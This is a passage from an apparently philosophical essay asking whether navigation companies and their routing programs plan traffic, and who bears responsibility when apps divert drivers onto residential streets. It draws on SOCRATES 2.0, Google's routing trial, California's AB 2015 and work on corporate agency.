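None of the teams plans the traffic. The team that lists penalties makes no predictions, and the team that simulates the traffic doesn't choose a penalty. But the company as a whole meets all four conditions. It also passes the test of changing a prediction, since it would set a penalty of 15 instead of 30 if someone changed the simulated time from 45 minutes to 55.

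Ordinary programs work the same way. No single instruction in Dijkstra's algorithm compares two journeys, but we still say that the program does. The parts have to be properly connected, however, so the company wouldn't be planning if its director ignored the teams' work and used the penalty from her last job. It also wouldn't be planning if it tried penalties at random and kept whichever worked.

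Several organisations might also plan together. SOCRATES 2.0, a European project, tested a service around Amsterdam that was meant to redirect drivers before a jam formed. It launched in December 2019 (Connected Automated Driving, *European project 'SOCRATES 2.0' launched pilot site with improved navigation service*, 2020). According to Huisken (2020), the public and private partners were to agree on a shared traffic prediction, shared goals, and conditions for rerouting drivers. Five data providers and three road authorities took part. If this worked as intended, the partners could have planned traffic together even if none could have done so alone.

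That wouldn't make the partnership an agent. List says that when villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, the individual villagers are still the agents. The partners in Amsterdam could similarly have shared a plan while remaining separate agents.

### Who is responsible for the traffic?

If a mapping service sends 2,000 drivers a day down a narrow street, each driver may save two minutes and add one car to the traffic. The program compares travel times using a map that doesn't include the residents, and no engineer chose the street. If people were responsible only for results they had planned, nobody would be responsible for the traffic there.

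People can be responsible for things they did not plan. A driver sees only her own route, but the company can see that thousands of its users are taking the same street, and it can add a penalty to that street so that the program recommends it less often. If the company knows about the problem and does nothing, it bears some responsibility for the traffic, even though neither it nor its program planned it.

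In the ten-city trial, Google deliberately gave some drivers slower routes for the benefit of others. RedState says Google told none of them, but iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that it is unclear whether drivers were informed and that Google wouldn't say whether local authorities knew. Drivers could ignore the directions, but that is little help to someone who assumes the recommended route is the fastest. A complaint about this should go to the company, because the program only used the route weights people had given it.

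Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if some groups are moral agents, corporations are not, and that we shouldn't criminally prosecute them. If he is right, the blame would fall on people within the company, but the company could still plan, since being a moral agent takes more than having goals and acting on them. List suggests that when AI systems make high-stakes decisions on their own, regulators should insist either that the systems function as moral agents or that someone else takes on the liability. A route finder can't weigh moral reasons, so if its decisions ever counted as high-stakes, the company that runs it would be the obvious one to take on the liability.

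AB 2015, a California law signed on 14 September 2026, requires the state's transport department to examine whether navigation apps move traffic from freeways onto local roads, and how this affects road wear, crashes and emergency response times. El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps* reports that the results are due by 1 January 2029 and that the law does not ban any app or fine anyone for following a suggested route.

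Cities could also do more of the planning themselves. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes a Google programme that offers transport agencies tools for measuring, simulating and optimising traffic. If a city used the simulation tools to decide which streets to protect, and Google applied the penalties the city asked for, the city would be the planner, and residents could complain to their elected officials.
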